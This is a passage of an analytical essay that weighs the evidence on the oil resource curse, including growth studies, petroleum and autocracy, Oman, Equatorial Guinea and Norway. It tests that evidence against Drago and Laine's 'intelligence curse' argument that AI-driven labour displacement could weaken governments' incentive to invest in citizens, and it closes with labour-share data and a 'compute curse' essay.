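The best-known evidence on growth comes from the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner. In *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (1995), they compared each country's natural resource exports in 1971, as a share of national income, with its growth from 1971 to 1989. Countries with high shares tended to grow more slowly, even after they allowed for initial income, trade policy, investment and the efficiency of government. Sachs and Warner (2001) reported that the result held with as many as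 nine other variables in the calculation. None of the countries with the very highest resource wealth in 1970 grew quickly over the next twenty years.

The weak point is the export share, which measures how much a country depends on resources, not how much it has. Suppose two countries each export $2 billion of oil, but the first has $18 billion of other income and the second has $2 billion. Oil makes up 10% of the first economy and 50% of the second, so the second looks far more "resource-rich", although the only difference is that it has less other income. If war or bad government kept its other industries small, those causes would also explain its slow growth.

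Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte found that countries with more resources had better growth and better institutions, and that conflict and poor institutions led to dependence on resources, according to *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a research summary from NYU DRI. The years that Sachs and Warner studied were also unusual, because oil prices soared in the 1970s and collapsed in the 1980s. An exporter that had borrowed against high prices was bound to do badly by 1989. The general claim that resources slow growth is therefore weak.

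### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

The political half of the resource curse matters more to Drago and Laine, and the evidence for it is better. Michael Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, did the most to establish it. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), he used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he reviewed other scholars' later findings and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. He made these claims about petroleum, not minerals in general.

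Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) is the most serious challenge to this research. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much besides oil, so a researcher who compares them may mistake the effects of history or geography for effects of oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800. If oil harms democracy, Venezuela should have become less democratic as its oil income rose. They examined 53 countries that relied on resources and found the expected pattern in only eight. In 19 countries democracy and resource income rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. They also found no resource curse in statistical tests on up to 163 countries.

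Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They pointed out that hardly any country produced much oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced even $100 of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. For most of the twentieth century, a handful of foreign companies such as Standard Oil and Shell also kept most of the rents from oil in poorer countries. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% to 98% by 1974. Governments had taken over the industry only in the 1960s and 1970s, so a theory about governments that depend on oil revenue could hardly have applied before then.

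Andersen and Ross also objected that comparing a country only with itself leaves no control group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, as Haber and Menaldo said, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy. The oil states' modest gains are therefore not evidence that oil is harmless to democracy. The table shows how often countries became democracies.

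| Period | Countries with at least $100 of oil per person | Countries with at least $500 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | Same rate as other countries | – |
| After 1980 | Less than half the rate of other countries | About a fifth of the rate of other countries |

Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, because they explain why the effect appears when it does. Their estimate of its size is less certain. They measure democracy on a scale from 0 to 100, on which the average score was about 46. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by one point if they assume that the effect of oil changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assume it changed in 1984. They also admit that they lack good enough data to prove that government takeovers caused the change. Even in the countries that the curse should affect most, oil explains only about 3%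 to 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores.

Andersen and Ross make two points that matter for any comparison with AI. Oil began to hold back democracy only once governments, instead of private companies, collected the rents. They also cite studies which find that oil income keeps autocracies from becoming democracies but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

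Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil income when they fear a revolt. The sultan of Oman was fighting a rebellion in the south when he began to expand public services.

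*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, ignores the differences between oil states. It lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine are more careful, but one of their main examples is also weak. They cite the $24 trillion of untapped minerals in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where almost three-quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day. Untapped minerals bring in no income, so they can't have freed the government from needing to tax. Congo's long wars are a more likely cause of its poverty.

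Norway is the standard exception. It saves much of its oil income in a national fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and it has one of the world's highest living standards. Drago and Laine credit excellent government for this, but they also quote Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who has advised the finance ministry. He doubts that other countries can copy Norway, which had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press before anyone found oil.

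Norway shows that oil need not ruin a democracy. But Norway was also peaceful, well educated and fairly prosperous when it found oil, so its case alone can't show that good institutions were the reason. Botswana, which van der Ploeg mentions alongside Norway, is a useful comparison because it was one of the poorest countries in the world when it found diamonds in the 1960s. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, looked at many countries and found that most became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

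Norway has also never been in the situation the intelligence curse describes. By Drago and Laine's own figures, its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegians still earn most of what their government spends, so the government has always needed them.

### Drago and Laine's argument

The argument starts from the claim that AI will replace human labour, including the most skilled. Drago and Laine imagine a large company in 2030 with access to a new AI system that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee. It costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee. They expect most companies to replace staff gradually, first hiring fewer graduates, then none, then laying off the most junior staff, perhaps in a recession, and more senior staff later. In a few companies, AI eventually replaces even the chief executive.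 Companies that hold back will lose out to competitors that move faster. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and caution could slow this down, and that the process will be uneven.

Income then moves from workers to the owners of AI and of the things it needs, such as chips, land and energy. In the fourth chapter of The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine predict that governments will therefore rely less on income tax and more on taxes from AI companies and the firms around them. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. By Drago and Laine's test, the curse is taking hold when a rich country's sources of revenue look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo than like the OECD average.

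In Drago and Laine's view, governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can vote, strike or revolt. If AI does the work, educating people no longer brings in money. Parents may still want human teachers, they write, but nobody in power will have a reason to fund the schools. If AI also runs the police and the army, people lose their means of resisting.

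Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the one in oil states. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to educate their people for the day it does, as Saudi Arabia now says it is doing. AI will keep improving and will not run out. An oil state also needs soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace.

Other writers reached similar conclusions around the same time. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that gets less revenue from its citizens will depend less on developing their abilities, also citing rentier states. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho argues that the wealthy will have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education once production and military strength no longer depend on population. Carvalho treats this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, while Drago and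 Laine call it the default.

### Whether AI companies are rentiers

An oil field lasts for decades, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors, as Anthropic's accounts show, and cheap open-weight models limit what it can charge. For these reasons, AI companies don't look much like rentiers.

Drago replies that he compares the incentives AI creates with those of the resource curse, and does not claim that AI behaves like a resource in other ways. Carvalho makes the point more precisely, noting that the danger of a few AI companies dominating the economy depends on how well they can keep competitors out, but the danger of the powerful losing interest in everyone else does not.

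Suppose, for example, that a government taxes wages at 30% and all other income at 20%, and that AI doubles national income while cutting wages by more than half.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 50 | 20 |
| Profits, interest and rent on land | 50 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 15 | 6 |
| Tax from other income | 10 | 36 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 14% |

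The 180 in the table doesn't have to go to a monopoly. If it went to thousands of competing companies that each earned an ordinary return on their chips and buildings, the government would still depend much less on workers. Drago and Laine make a related argument in their third chapter. They say talent is hard to buy today because it is rare and hard to judge, but anyone who can pay for chips will be able to copy the best AI researcher. They argue that people who are rich when that happens would stay ahead for good, whichever lab has the best model.

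This defence reconciles the argument with the facts about competition, but it makes oil less useful as evidence. Drago and Laine's argument depends most on the claim that governments stop investing in people once they stop taxing them, and Andersen and Ross's findings support that claim only where the government itself collects the oil income. Private companies now collect the income from AI, as foreign companies did from oil before the 1970s, when oil did no measurable harm to democracy. The parallel isn't exact, because an AI company can lobby its own government in ways that a foreign oil company could not. But if the evidence on oil applies to AI at all, it applies most clearly to a state that owns the AI industry or taxes it so heavily that it needs little other revenue.

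That is a problem for the token tax, because a government that came to live on the tax would have the same kind of income as a rentier state. Under the proposal, governments would pass the tax soon, while they still depend on workers and have a reason to protect them. Norway suggests that the order of events matters, since a country that settles how to share the money while its voters still have power has a better chance of keeping to the agreement.

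### Countries without AI companies

Most governments could not become rentiers, because the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. Suppose a bank in another country replaces 100 clerks, who earn 20,000 euros each, with an AI service. The government used to collect 30% of their pay, so it loses 600,000 euros. If competition keeps the price of the service down to 200,000 euros, the bank's profit rises by 1.8 million, and a 20% tax on profits brings back 360,000. If the supplier has no competitors and charges 1.8 million, the bank's profit rises by only 200,000 and the government gets back 40,000. The 1.8 million that the bank used to spend on wages then goes to a foreign company.

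Competition among AI companies therefore matters a great deal to importing countries, although it does little to weaken Drago and Laine's argument about incentives. Unlike an oil state, an importing country's government is short of money. It still needs whatever its people can earn and has a strong reason to help them earn more, but it may lack the means. Drago and Laine expect the gains to be very unequal between countries, and doubt that a rich state would extend a basic income to foreigners. The Gulf states, which are buying American chips subject to conditions, could become richer from AI, but they are already rentier states, and AI would only add to the income they get without taxing wages.

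### Whether voters would lose their power

Rich democracies already spend heavily on people who do no paid work. Public pensions cost OECD countries about 8% of national income on average, and governments that try to cut them tend to suffer politically, because pensioners vote. Votes could also protect other people who no longer earn a living. In the made-up economy above, the government collects 42 after AI arrives, up from 25, so it could afford more generous support. That support should also become cheaper to provide as AI cuts the cost of making things.

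Drago and Laine answer that wealth has never satisfied the ambitions of the powerful, and that people who live on charity can't rely on it. They add that states compete, so a government that spends its AI income on its citizens may fall behind one that spends it on more AI. They cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that large reductions in inequality have come from wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues, and hardly ever from political choice.

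They also dispute that voting would keep its force. In their account, democracy spread because countries with educated, free and productive citizens became richer and stronger than others. One of their examples is the ancient shift from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth spread more evenly. They expect power to be concentrated again if armies become fleets of drones.

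These examples make it plausible that technology shapes political systems, but the changes took centuries and don't show how an established democracy would respond within ten or twenty years. The evidence from oil is more recent and somewhat reassuring. Oil income has helped autocrats stay in power, but countries that were already democratic have mostly stayed democratic. Drago and Laine accept part of this, writing that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. Their argument is more worrying for a country such as Equatorial Guinea than for Norway. Drago and Laine think that rulers who share the money because they fear a revolt, as in Oman, would lose that reason if AI made revolts easy to detect and crush.

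Drago and Laine do not think any of this is inevitable. They recommend building AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, spreading control of it widely, and strengthening democratic institutions before the income arrives.

### The labour share so far

The labour share is falling in the United States, as we would expect if AI were already moving income away from workers. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from producing the country's output, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026).

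The figure is very weak evidence about the effects of AI. The share was about 57% in 2000 and about 53% in 2019, so more than half of the fall came before ChatGPT existed. Economists have blamed the decline on cheaper machines, imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies that employ few people. Pay can also rise even as the share falls. If total income grows by 6% in a year and pay grows by 4%, the share drops from 50% to about 49%.

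The AI boom could also lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. Chipmakers are earning very large profits, which count as income that doesn't go to employees. Gross domestic income also includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year. A company that buys chips lasting five years records far more depreciation each year than if it had spent the same amount on buildings lasting forty, which lowers the labour share although nobody is richer for it. If the investment boom ended, some of the fall might reverse.

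Drago and Laine's own test gives a clearer answer. In the 2025 financial year, taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supplied more than 80% of American federal revenue, and corporate tax supplied about 9%. Some of the income tax came from gains on shares, including shares in AI companies, but the government still gets most of its revenue from people who work. The early job losses that Drago and Laine describe could happen long before that changed, so the test would give a late warning.

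### The "compute curse"

*Compute Curse*, a 2026 essay that its author labels "romantic speculation", uses the same analogy to make a different claim, that abundant compute is already crowding out other kinds of work, much as Dutch gas crowded out factories. Because bigger models reliably get better scores, they draw money and researchers away from slower research that might matter more. The author thinks this began decades before modern AI, when programmers who could count on faster chips every year wrote wasteful software and talented people chose software over biology or materials science.

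Some of this waste is sensible. An engineer's time costs more than the memory that a badly written program uses, so a company may be right to ship the program and never optimise it. The argument about people and money is stronger, because someone who spends a career on larger language models isn't available to design better batteries. The essay has no estimate of how much work has been lost this way, and its author concedes that slower growth in compute might have meant less progress of every kind.
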